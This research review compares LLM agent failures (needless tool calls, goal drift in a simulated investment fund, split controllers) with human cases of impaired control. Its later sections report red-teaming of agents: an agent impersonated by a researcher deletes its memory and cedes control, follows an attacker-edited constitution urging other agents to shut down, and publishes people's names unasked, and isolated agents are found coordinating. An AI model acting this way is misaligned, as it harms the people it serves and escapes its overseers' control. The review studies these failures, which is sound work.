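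Qian and colleagues also gave two agent programs 50 problems that required no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. One program used its file system 35 times, sometimes to save results it had already saved. The other called a code-writing tool on one problem after it had produced the answer, a little like Shallice's patient, who reached for objects between tasks.

Newer models do this too. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) let models run code while solving maths problems. On easy problems, GPT-5.2 ran code about once every ten questions and Gemini 3 nearly once per question. Access to the tool lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3 to 95.0 per cent and Gemini 3's from 98.0 to 86.5. These drops may be slightly exaggerated, because a problem counted as easy if the model had solved it at least half the time without the tool, so lucky successes inflate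 the accuracy without it. But the number of calls barely depended on difficulty. Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 calls on easy problems and 0.88 on hard ones.

### Information the model does not use

An agent might call tools needlessly because nothing inside it registers whether it needs them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using tasks that ranged from trivial to almost impossible without a tool. Arithmetic tasks, for example, ranged from adding 20 and 20 to calculations with trillions. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

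The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it began its reply, and trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It also worked within each level of difficulty, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

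This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The classifier may rely on signs, such as the type of task, that don't affect whether the model calls a tool. Still, when Sun and colleagues used the classifier's output to write the first sentence of each reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", the models made 38 per cent fewer calls and their accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Asking the models to use tools sparingly worked less well, because they also made fewer of the calls they needed.

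The researchers also prompted the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Two Llama models then wrote that they would call one but never produced a valid call, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent. This resembles the behaviour of Luria's patient, who said "I must raise my hand!" but did not raise it. However, the models may only have got the format of the call wrong.

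In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where information about needing a tool stops affecting whether the model calls one. They found one direction in the network's activity that corresponds to needing a tool and another that corresponds to calling one. In the late layers, which determine the next word, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so a strong signal along one does little to predict the signal along the other. Unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles in a network with thousands of dimensions, so the result suggests that the two signals are not connected there. It gives no evidence that anything is blocking a connection.

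### A tool that stops the model answering

A tool can also change what a model does even when the model doesn't call it. For *When Tools Get in the Way* (September 2026), Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory, such as what the capital of Australia is. They asked each question with and without giving the model a tool that covered the same subject but could not supply the answer. For the Australia question, the tool looked up current data about places, such as population. The researchers did not tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it.

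Without a tool, the six models answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly. With one, they answered 63.5 per cent.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool available and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
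| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Needless tool calls may explain much of Llama's drop, but they can't explain Flash-Lite's. With a tool available, Flash-Lite failed 383 of the 500 questions but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 344 of its failures involved no call. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available.

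This is more than overuse of a tool, because an agent can make a needless call and still answer, as Grok did every time. Flash-Lite seems to have treated the tool as a description of its job. The closest human comparison is Lhermitte's apartment, where the word "museum" was enough to make two patients behave like visitors. The models did worst on subjects where the tool's function most resembled what the question asked for. For example, a tool for definite integrals, which give a number, was offered with questions about indefinite integrals, which give a formula.

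Paturi and colleagues then added four sentences to the system prompt, telling the models that tools are optional and do not limit what they may answer. The average across the six models rose to 88.0 per cent. The models could therefore still give most of the lost answers, and had apparently misjudged what the developer wanted. Besnard and colleagues offer a similar explanation for patients who use whatever the examiner hands them. Developers usually list a tool in a prompt for a reason, so listing one is closer to handing someone a glass, as in the induced method, than to leaving the glass on a desk, as in the incidental method.

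On questions that did need the tool, the instruction also reduced GPT-OSS's rate of calling it from 94.4 to 72.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers from 95.4 to 86.8 per cent. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of them hardly had the problem, so giving a model tools does not inevitably cause it.

### What the training rewards

An agent that calls too many tools may have nothing wrong with its control over its actions. Zeng and colleagues point out that training often rewards a model for a correct final answer and charges it nothing for the calls it makes along the way. In their analysis, a call is worthwhile if

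(chance of being right with the tool − chance without it) × reward > extra cost of the call.

If calls are free, the tiniest improvement justifies one. Zeng and colleagues describe this as rational overuse.

The researchers tested the idea by training models on maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, a seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued training but deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. In later tests, this model made 66.7 per cent fewer calls than one trained only on correctness, and a larger model made 60.7 per cent fewer. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by about one point in the larger.

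A simplified calculation shows why such a small penalty matters. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the model is right 98 per cent of the time without help. If it answers directly, its expected score is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If it calls the tool once, its expected score is at most 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, even if the tool makes it right every time.

On this account, the agent is less like a patient with utilization behaviour than like a person with Parkinson's disease whose medication has made gambling more attractive, and better control would not reduce its tool calls. The account also helps explain the puzzle in Sun and colleagues' results, because if calls carry no penalty, training would do little to connect information about whether a tool is needed to the decision to call one.

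But the lack of a penalty for tool calls can't be the whole explanation. Tools made Gemini 3 less accurate on easy problems, and a model that optimized only for accuracy would avoid calls that lower it. Zeng and colleagues think that models also underestimate what they know. They had Qwen3-8B answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. When it had tools, it still averaged 2.2 calls on the problems it almost always got right without them. A reward for correct answers also wouldn't teach Flash-Lite to stop identifying an anemometer. Developers often want an assistant to stay within a narrow role, and models may have learned to infer that role from their tools, but Paturi and colleagues leave open why the models differ so much.

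### Stroop without a clock

Researchers have given language models several of the tests psychologists use to measure control. In people, the main result of these tests is usually a delay. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that in the original Stroop experiment, naming 100 ink colours took 110.3 seconds when the words named other colours and 63.3 seconds for plain squares. People still mostly get the colour right. A model that receives the task as text has no deadline, so researchers usually count its errors instead of timing it.

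*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 54 open models and compared them with published human data. Its Stroop task gave each word a written colour label instead of coloured ink. In the flanker task, the model had to report the direction of the middle arrow in a row and ignore the arrows on either side. In the go/no-go task, it had to respond to one colour and withhold its response to another.

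| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour clash | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: extra errors when the arrows clash | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses when none was due | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

In the Stroop task, the gap between models and people shrinks from 32 points to about four in the larger models, and because there are only nine of these, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The flanker gap does not shrink, but the average for all 54 models is misleading because many of them did badly even when the arrows agreed, and a model that guesses on every trial shows no interference. Among the 18 models that did better than chance when the arrows agreed, interference was 32 points greater than in people.

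The larger models' perfect go/no-go score is weak evidence about their capacity for inhibition. People fail at this task largely because they are hurrying and their finger has already started to move. Hou and colleagues removed the time limit and the movement, so the models only had to follow a simple rule about which word to write. They also didn't test people on the text versions or include any closed models, and all but three of the models answered without reasoning first.

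A model can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to control. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models a flanker task with letters. When the surrounding letters clashed with the central one, the models were right on only about 40 to 60 per cent of trials, compared with 93 to 96 per cent for people. But guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent, and they acknowledge that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre.

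Image-based tests restore the real coloured words of the Stroop task but not its time pressure. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (October 2026), most of the models did markedly worse when the word and its colour clashed. The question, "What color is the word in this image?", could also mean the colour that the word names. Larger scale, training to follow instructions and changes to the question's wording all reduced the interference without removing it, though the effect of wording varied.

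### Interference behind a correct answer

A better counterpart to the human delay may be the probability a model gives to each answer, because it can reveal interference even when the answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that within a certain document "doctor" means "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". The familiar meaning favours "hospital". In a control version, a word with weaker associations, such as "class", took the place of "doctor". Wang measured

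interference = advantage of "forest" over "hospital" in the control version − its advantage in the "doctor" version,

where the advantage is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

In one small model, the advantage was 16.78 with the control word "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. Converted from logarithms, these figures mean that "forest" was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" with "class", but only about 3,000 times as likely with "doctor". The model would almost certainly have answered correctly both times, so a test that counted errors would have missed the effect. All 11 open models that Wang tested showed interference on average, but it was weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

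Wang then tried to remove the interference in five of the smallest models, using prompts that redefined a word as its opposite. Copying the network's activity at three key words from the control version of the prompt restored almost all of the advantage the right answer had lost. One of those words was the new meaning. When Wang took the activity for that word from an unrelated prompt instead, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the right answer lost even more support. Similarly, in the toy competition over the cup of tea, suppressing the urge to drink is not enough to get the cup passed across.

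These experiments show that familiar responses compete with instructions in language models, as they do in people. They are weak evidence that large models have poor control over which one prevails, at least in a short task with one clear instruction.

### A fund manager under pressure

An agent has more chances to depart from its goal during a longer task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and information about shares, which it used tools to buy and sell. It also received news and emails favouring an opposing goal, such as profit, but no direct instruction to change its own.

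Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available money into suitable shares when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, scores under environmental pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding two sentences to the prompt, with instructions to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions, removed most of the drift.

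Stronger wording was not enough in another version, where the agent had to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

The original goal's distance back in the context seems to explain only part of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one piece of text, most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion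 were not statistically significant.

If this explanation is right, the mechanism resembles a habit formed within a single conversation. Each past purchase in the context makes a similar purchase more likely, while the goal remains in the system prompt. The model's weights do not change, so the habit should disappear in a new conversation.

### Drift that passes from one agent to another

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit.

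The researchers then had each newer model take over the fund for ten more quarters from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the correct goal. In a harder version, where the transcript included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely.

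A model's own history can also make it lose its goal. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit.

Models that give priority to the system prompt do not necessarily resist drift best. An agent can evidently reject an instruction that conflicts with its system prompt and still follow a conflicting example. When a user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

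Some of the drift may be a reasonable misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included money already invested. A new manager might also assume that a predecessor had good reasons for choosing certain shares. The transfer experiment under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini transcript. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and most models returned to that goal after taking over.

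### Stating the goal and following it

People who neglected the plus or minus sign in Duncan's task could still state the rule afterwards, but the agents that drifted from their goals in 2025 often could not state those goals. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of a run, GPT-4o mini gave one that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely drifted, never did. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have replaced its goal, although the original was still in its context.

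Some of the 2026 results are much closer to goal neglect. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and described two poorly performing holdings as "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", even though its instructions covered existing investments as well as new money. Other models also followed the goal when investing new money but kept old shares that conflicted with it.

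The comparison with goal neglect in people has limits. A model can state its goal by copying the system prompt, so a correct statement is weaker evidence of understanding than it is in a person. Drift can also begin after many quarters of success, unlike most goal neglect. The reason Qwen3-235B gave for keeping the shares might reflect a misreading of its instructions, or it might be a confabulation.

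Researchers could test an agent that has inherited drift by restating its goal just before it acts, as they might with a patient. If the agent then sells the old shares, the goal had probably lost influence. If it repeats the goal but keeps the shares, the transcript's example is probably too strong, or the agent has misunderstood what the goal requires.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) explains that an agent's drift from its goal is hard to notice because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. Agent systems now commonly break a task into smaller goals and check the result before they finish, but by the time they check, the agent may have done a lot of work towards the wrong goal. This is one reason to add a separate controller that watches the agent while it works.

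## AI systems built with a separate controller or a team of agents

An agent can say one thing while doing another if separate programs control its speech and its actions. The AI company Altera ran into this problem when it put groups of agents, some with more than a thousand members, into the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two agents, Abby and Bob. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The program that talks for Abby replies "Sure thing!", while the program that chooses her actions sends her off exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

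Each of Altera's agents contained ten modules that ran at the same time, so that slow planning would not delay a quick reply. Ahn and colleagues compare the risk that these modules will contradict each other to the effect of cutting the corpus callosum, after which a person's hands may work against each other. The comparison is loose. A split-brain patient fails when one hemisphere lacks a fact that the other has, but two modules could both know about a request and still disagree on how to respond, because each makes its own choice.

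Altera's solution was a module called the Cognitive Controller. It receives selected information from the agent's shared record of its own state, makes one high-level decision, and sends that decision to the other modules. The decision strongly influences what the agent says.

A controller can make a modular agent more coherent without making its decisions any better. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five modules each choose between the same two options, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If they choose independently, all five agree only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). If a controller that is also right 90 per cent of the time chooses for all of them, they always agree, but one time in ten they agree on the wrong option.

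Ahn and colleagues give little evidence that their controller helped. Their agents tended to act in line with their own goals. For example, agents with a farmer's goals gathered seeds, and those with an artist's goals picked flowers. But the researchers never tested the agents without the controller. They removed other modules, such as one that compares an action's expected and actual results, but even the most basic version of the agent kept the controller. They also didn't measure how often the agents' speech and actions disagreed.

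They mention a simpler solution, which is to have the language model produce the words and the action in one output. They expect this to fail for an agent that must also control its gaze, face and limbs, but it would probably be enough for Abby.

### A simple default and a costly override

Altera's engineers decided in advance which module would be in charge. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues instead asked why a brain would develop separate systems for habit and control in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023). Botvinick, who helped develop the theory of conflict monitoring, was a coauthor.

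Their agent has two neural networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy, a set of probabilities for the possible actions. The other produces a control policy, which can override the default and always determines what the agent does. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + departure of the control policy from the default),

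where λ is a number that sets how much the two costs matter. The best default is therefore a simple one that suits most situations, and the control policy should depart from it only when the extra reward is worth the cost.

The researchers measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra information needed to describe the control policy's choices to someone who expects the default. In the tea example, if the default policy drinks the tea 90 per cent of the time and passes it 10 per cent of the time, and a control policy reverses these figures, the departure is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. The scores here assume that passing the cup earns 1 and drinking the tea earns 0, and they leave out the complexity of the default, which is the same either way. If λ is 0.1, the control policy scores 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and following the default scores only 0.1. If λ is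 0.4, the control policy scores about −0.11, so the agent does better by mostly drinking the tea.

In one experiment, the agent learned to navigate a grid to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. One goal came up more often. The default network's design allowed it to use the cue, but it learned to ignore it. When the researchers switched off the control network, the agent went to the more common goal every time.

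Moskovitz and colleagues compare this ablation to Ciaramelli's research on navigation after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Failed journeys often ended at a familiar place. Frequent reminders of the destination helped, as did repeating it aloud, but a general prompt to pay attention that didn't mention the destination made no difference. This suggests that the reminders worked by restoring the goal.

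The comparison between the patient and the agent does not extend to reminders. Something in the patient could still use the goal once a reminder made it available. A reminder should have no effect on the agent without its control network, because the remaining network does not respond to the cue, however often it appears.

The same design reproduced several findings about the Stroop task. The default network attended only to the word. The control network departed from it most, and the agent responded most slowly, when the agent had to name an ink colour that clashed with the word. Given a choice, the agent preferred a version of the task with fewer clashes, as people do.

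These matches are qualitative and come from small networks that the researchers trained separately for each kind of task. The design also rules out an alien hand in an intact agent, because the control policy always determines the final action and the default policy can't override it while the control network is working.

The agent can still form a habit. After long training on a rewarded action, it was slower to give up the action when the reward no longer depended on it. The action had become part of the default policy, which made it harder for the control policy to do anything else. This complicates the question of whether people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have strong habits or weak goals, because in this model a stronger habit makes control harder.

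### A planner made from six copies of one model

A language model will sometimes make a move that it would correctly call illegal if asked about it separately. According to *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, models can often carry out the separate functions that planning requires but struggle to coordinate them to pursue a goal.

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, tried to supply the coordination from outside. They built a planner from six modules, each using GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually a few examples. One module sets a subgoal and another proposes moves. A monitor checks each proposal against the rules and sends illegal moves back with an explanation. A predictor works out the result of a move, an evaluator estimates how many steps would remain, and the last module determines whether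 the planner has reached its goal.

The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks, one disk at a time, between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers rewrote it as a puzzle about lists of numbers so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions of the original.

| System | Three-disk puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
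| GPT-4, no examples | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Copies of GPT-4 debating the answer | 25% | 24% |
| Full planner | 74% | 0% |
| Planner without subgoals | 50% | 0% |
| Planner without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Planner without the monitor | 27% | 31% |

The comparison with 11 per cent overstates the planner's advantage, because its modules had examples to work from. GPT-4 scored 50 per cent when the researchers gave it worked reasoning and the planner's strategy for choosing subgoals. The planner also used a lot of computation, averaging about 43 calls to the model per puzzle. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, since the debate also used several copies of GPT-4 and did worse than one copy with the same examples.

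Without the monitor, the planner made illegal moves about as often as GPT-4 given no examples. Yet the monitor was also GPT-4, so it had the same knowledge as the module that proposed the moves. The planner did better with the monitor because it had to use that knowledge before each move, and because the check blocked illegal moves.

Mondal and colleagues also tested the planner on finding rewards in a set of connected rooms. When they closed one route and opened another, the planner solved 85 per cent of the problems, compared with 69 per cent for the best version of GPT-4 alone. When they changed how much each reward was worth, which is close to the devaluation test for habits, the planner solved 48 per cent and the best versions of GPT-4 alone solved 54 per cent. Each test had only 13 problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign that separate modules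 made the agent better at responding to changes in the value of rewards.

The only two models tested, GPT-4 (from 2023) and Llama3-70B, are old. The results show that separate modules can help a weak planner, but not that a current model would need them.

### The case for an artificial prefrontal cortex

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that agents need a separate controller. They liken a large language model to the back of the brain, which they associate with stored knowledge. In their view, the model is in the same state as a patient with frontal damage, who speaks fluently and knows a great deal but can't carry out a plan with many steps. They claim that more training on text won't fix this.

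They propose an "artificial prefrontal cortex", software around the model that breaks goals into steps, manages memory and chooses tools. It would include a counterpart of the anterior cingulate cortex to monitor for conflict, errors and drift from the goal. They also want the controller to run on the user's own device, because a controller in a distant data centre would respond slowly and might act on out-of-date information about the user's files.

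Tian and colleagues describe their analogy as functional, not anatomical, but it is weak even as a comparison of functions. When a patient loses the ability to plan after frontal damage, that is evidence that the damaged area was needed for planning. A language model that plans badly has not lost an ability. It may just have had too little training on long tasks, and if so, more of that training could help without adding a new part.

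A single large model might therefore learn to do the controller's work with the same network that holds its knowledge. GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited drift in the fund-manager experiments without a separate controller. Tian and colleagues partly concede this, saying that large models can often absorb their own reasoning errors. They think small models that run on phones and other devices need explicit self-correction most. They mostly answer objections about whether agents should run in the cloud, so they leave open whether a large model needs a separate controller.

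The dual-process network supports each side in part. The division of labour between its two networks came from training, which suggests that engineers need not design every function of a controller by hand. But the researchers built in the two networks and a penalty for departing from the default, and the agent learned new tasks faster than a similar one trained without that penalty. A fair test for current models would compare how long a single model and a version with a controller keep to their goal when both have the same amount of computation.

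A separate part can stop an action after the model has produced it, as the planner's monitor did. Better training may not provide this advantage.

### An agent that could not stop replying

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nothing has that power. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tested six agents and tried to break them. The agents had their own email accounts and computers, and talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat platform.

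One agent, Ash, had published the names of several researchers without asking them. One of them complained, rejected every remedy Ash offered, and finally told it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but then replied to the next person who addressed it. Ash couldn't mute itself or ignore a message, so each new message triggered another reply. It also couldn't leave, because only an administrator could remove it. Simple software outside the model could have enforced its decisions to stop replying and to leave.

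In another case, a second agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages, which appeared under its own user name, for messages from another copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did nothing about it, and Flux worked out the mistake by itself after about six minutes. The researcher had asked Ash only to compare notes with Flux on their projects, so Ash had no particular reason to step in. The planner's monitor, by contrast, was assigned to check every move and could send it back.

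### Caution that stays behind

Agents often delegate part of a task to a subagent, which starts with its own context, so any restraint the parent acquired during its work may not carry over. Shapira and colleagues' clearest evidence for this concern comes from a single agent in two conversations.

A researcher changed their Discord name to match Ash's owner's and asked for privileged access. Ash checked the user's permanent ID, found that it didn't match the owner's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign control of the agent.

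The model and its owner were the same in both channels, but the model's suspicion in the first conversation had no influence on the second. A subagent is in a similar position if its parent passes on a task without the reasons for being careful. For example, if a parent that has learned to distrust a certain sender asked a subagent to "deal with the unread messages", the subagent would have no reason to treat that sender differently.

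Giving the subagent the parent's whole transcript would preserve the warning, but the fund-manager experiments showed that a transcript can also pass on drift. A short list of standing restrictions would avoid some of that risk, although the parent would have to know which restrictions the subagent would need.

Agents can also persuade one another to be more cautious. A researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but Doug refused and Mira moved it. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to learn about their file systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

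Developers do not always want more communication between agents. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated, which is the reverse of a disconnection.

### When agreement adds nothing

Doug and Mira also received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking whoever was using the Discord account, and accepted the reply that it was Andy. An impostor would have given the same reply. Each agent then treated the other's conclusion as support for its own, and one of them called this "good redundancy".

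Redundancy helps only if the checks can fail separately. Suppose each agent would miss a stolen account 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If both ask whoever is using the account whether it has been stolen, they will make the same mistake, and the second agent will increase confidence without improving protection.

The same two agents worked together much better on a practical problem. Doug had learned to download research papers and tried to teach Mira, whose computer had no browser and kept running into a test designed to block automated visitors. Mira tried each suggestion and reported what went wrong, and eventually one of Doug's alternative links worked. Here the agents had different information because they were using different computers, and the result of each attempt didn't depend on what either of them believed.

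### Managers that are easy to persuade

A team can also put one agent in charge of others. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a shop, at first alone and without much financial success. In the second phase, Anthropic tried to put more pressure on Claudius to perform by giving it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash that had a tool for setting objectives.

The Decoder reports that Claudius's direct discounts fell by about 80 per cent and it gave away half as many items, but that the new chief executive struggled with authority. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from having a manager, because Anthropic also gave Claudius several new tools, including one that let it collect payment before ordering goods.

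An AI manager is likely to share the weaknesses of the agents below it if it runs on a similar model. If a customer's story persuades the shopkeeper to offer a discount, it may well persuade the manager to approve it, particularly if the manager hears it from the shopkeeper. GPT-4 could supervise GPT-4 in the Tower of Hanoi because the monitor had a narrow question and fixed rules. Deciding whether a customer deserves a discount takes judgement, so a second opinion from a similar model is a much weaker safeguard. A fixed limit on discounts would work more like the monitor, because it applies a set rule.

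However, rules don't protect an agent if the wrong person can change them. One of the researchers in Shapira and colleagues' study persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, as the document instructed. It also sent the constitution to another agent without being asked. Ash was following its rules consistently, and stronger top-down control would only have made it follow them more closely.

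## Whether a divided system is a set of agents

Ash, the agent that kept announcing it was "done responding" and then responded again, was one program with one set of instructions. A split-brain patient whose hands fight over a shirt has two hemispheres that each receive information the other lacks. This difference matters when deciding whether to describe either case as several agents in one system.

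| Case | Right goal still represented? | Rival source of action? | Act owned? | Error noticed? | Does noticing stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien hand | yes | yes, often a nearby object | no | yes | no |
| Hands in conflict after callosotomy | yes, in at least one hemisphere | yes, the other hemisphere | often not | yes | not reliably |
| Utilization behaviour | unclear | yes, the object | yes | no | a reminder works briefly |
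| Compulsion | yes | yes, an urge or a wish for relief | yes | usually | no |
| Gambling on a dopamine agonist | partly | probably a changed value | yes | often denied | unknown |
| Goal neglect | yes, in words | not needed | not tested | seldom without help | usually |
| Answer thrashing | yes | yes, a memorised response | often not | yes | usually, but late |
| Steered Llama-3.3-70B | yes, in the prompt | yes, the added pattern | not tested | in 7% of answers | about half the time |
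| Needless tool use | yes | yes, the tool or a reward for using it | not tested | seldom | an instruction helps |
| Inherited goal drift | often | yes, the earlier transcript | not tested | sometimes | sometimes |
| Ash's replies | yes | yes, each new message | not tested | apparently | no |

The second column is less certain than it looks, because it rests mainly on what patients and models say their goals are.

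### Noticing an error and correcting it

The last two columns often differ. An error can go uncorrected even after the person notices it. SA, whose right hand grasped whatever came near it, knew she did not want to grasp but could not stop. Mr J knows that he is performing his rituals and has done so for 31 years. The brain can also correct an error that the person never notices, as when SA's healthy left hand cancelled responses to arrows she had not consciously seen.

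People with goal neglect seem mainly to fail to notice their errors. When the experimenter pointed out each mistake, people in their sixties all managed to follow the plus or minus sign. In most of the other cases, the cause of the error is still present when the correction begins, as the added pattern was when Llama restarted its answers. Patients with an alien hand compensate by holding it with the other hand. Ash had no similar way to restrain itself, because it could not mute itself. A better error detector would probably help someone with goal neglect but do little for SA or Ash.

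The table also raises a problem for Wolpe and colleagues' idea that a movement feels alien when it conflicts with an intact intention. The idea fits the alien hand, and it fits utilization behaviour, in which the patient reports no conflict and accepts the act. But compulsions conflict with what people want, and people still regard them as their own acts. Perhaps a ritual feels like the person's own act because, unlike grasping a passing object, it also serves something the person wants, such as relief.

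### A supervisor that imposes order

On one view, a supervisor imposes coherence, as in Norman and Shallice's theory. Altera's engineers reasoned similarly when they put one module in charge of the others.

This view can explain utilization behaviour as a failure of the supervisor. The alien hand is harder to explain. SA almost always squeezed with the correct hand in the experiment, so she seems to have had a working supervisor that could not fully control one of her hands.

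A supervisor also has to be coherent itself. People with ventromedial damage don't rank their options consistently, and perfect control over their actions wouldn't change that, because they would still be acting on inconsistent choices. A supervisor can spread one set of goals through a system, but something else has to make those goals consistent.

### Routines without goals

A second view is that coherence emerges from competition among routines, none of which needs to represent the purpose of the whole system. A routine, or schema, has a goal only in the sense that some condition ends it, as drinking ends when the cup is empty. Practice has strengthened the useful routines, and the surroundings usually cue one at a time, so the routine that wins tends to be appropriate. Some theories of multitasking extend this view to subtasks that resolve conflicts over resources among themselves.

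This explains ordinary morning routines well, along with the slips people make in them. It also helps explain why people with a severed corpus callosum manage most of daily life, since both hemispheres have the same habits and see the same surroundings.

An account based on competition between routines works less well when the right action is weak or new. Luria's patient said he must raise his hand but did not. No stronger routine was blocking the movement, so removing a competitor would not have helped him. He needed activation that neither habit nor the light provided. The patients who toured Lhermitte's "museum" raise a different difficulty, because their routines depended on a belief about where they were as well as on the objects in front of them.

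### Parts with goals of their own

According to the third view, the parts have goals, and coherence is a settlement among them. Its supporters disagree about how fully developed a part's goal must be.

The best-known version is *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Its section *Conflict* describes a child playing with blocks. One agent, Builder, wants to stack them, and another, Wrecker, wants to knock them down. Both are subordinates of Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. A long dispute between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks, and the child may switch to the dolls. In *Glossary of Terms*, Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise, which says that other agents take control if an agent's subordinates don't settle their conflict soon.

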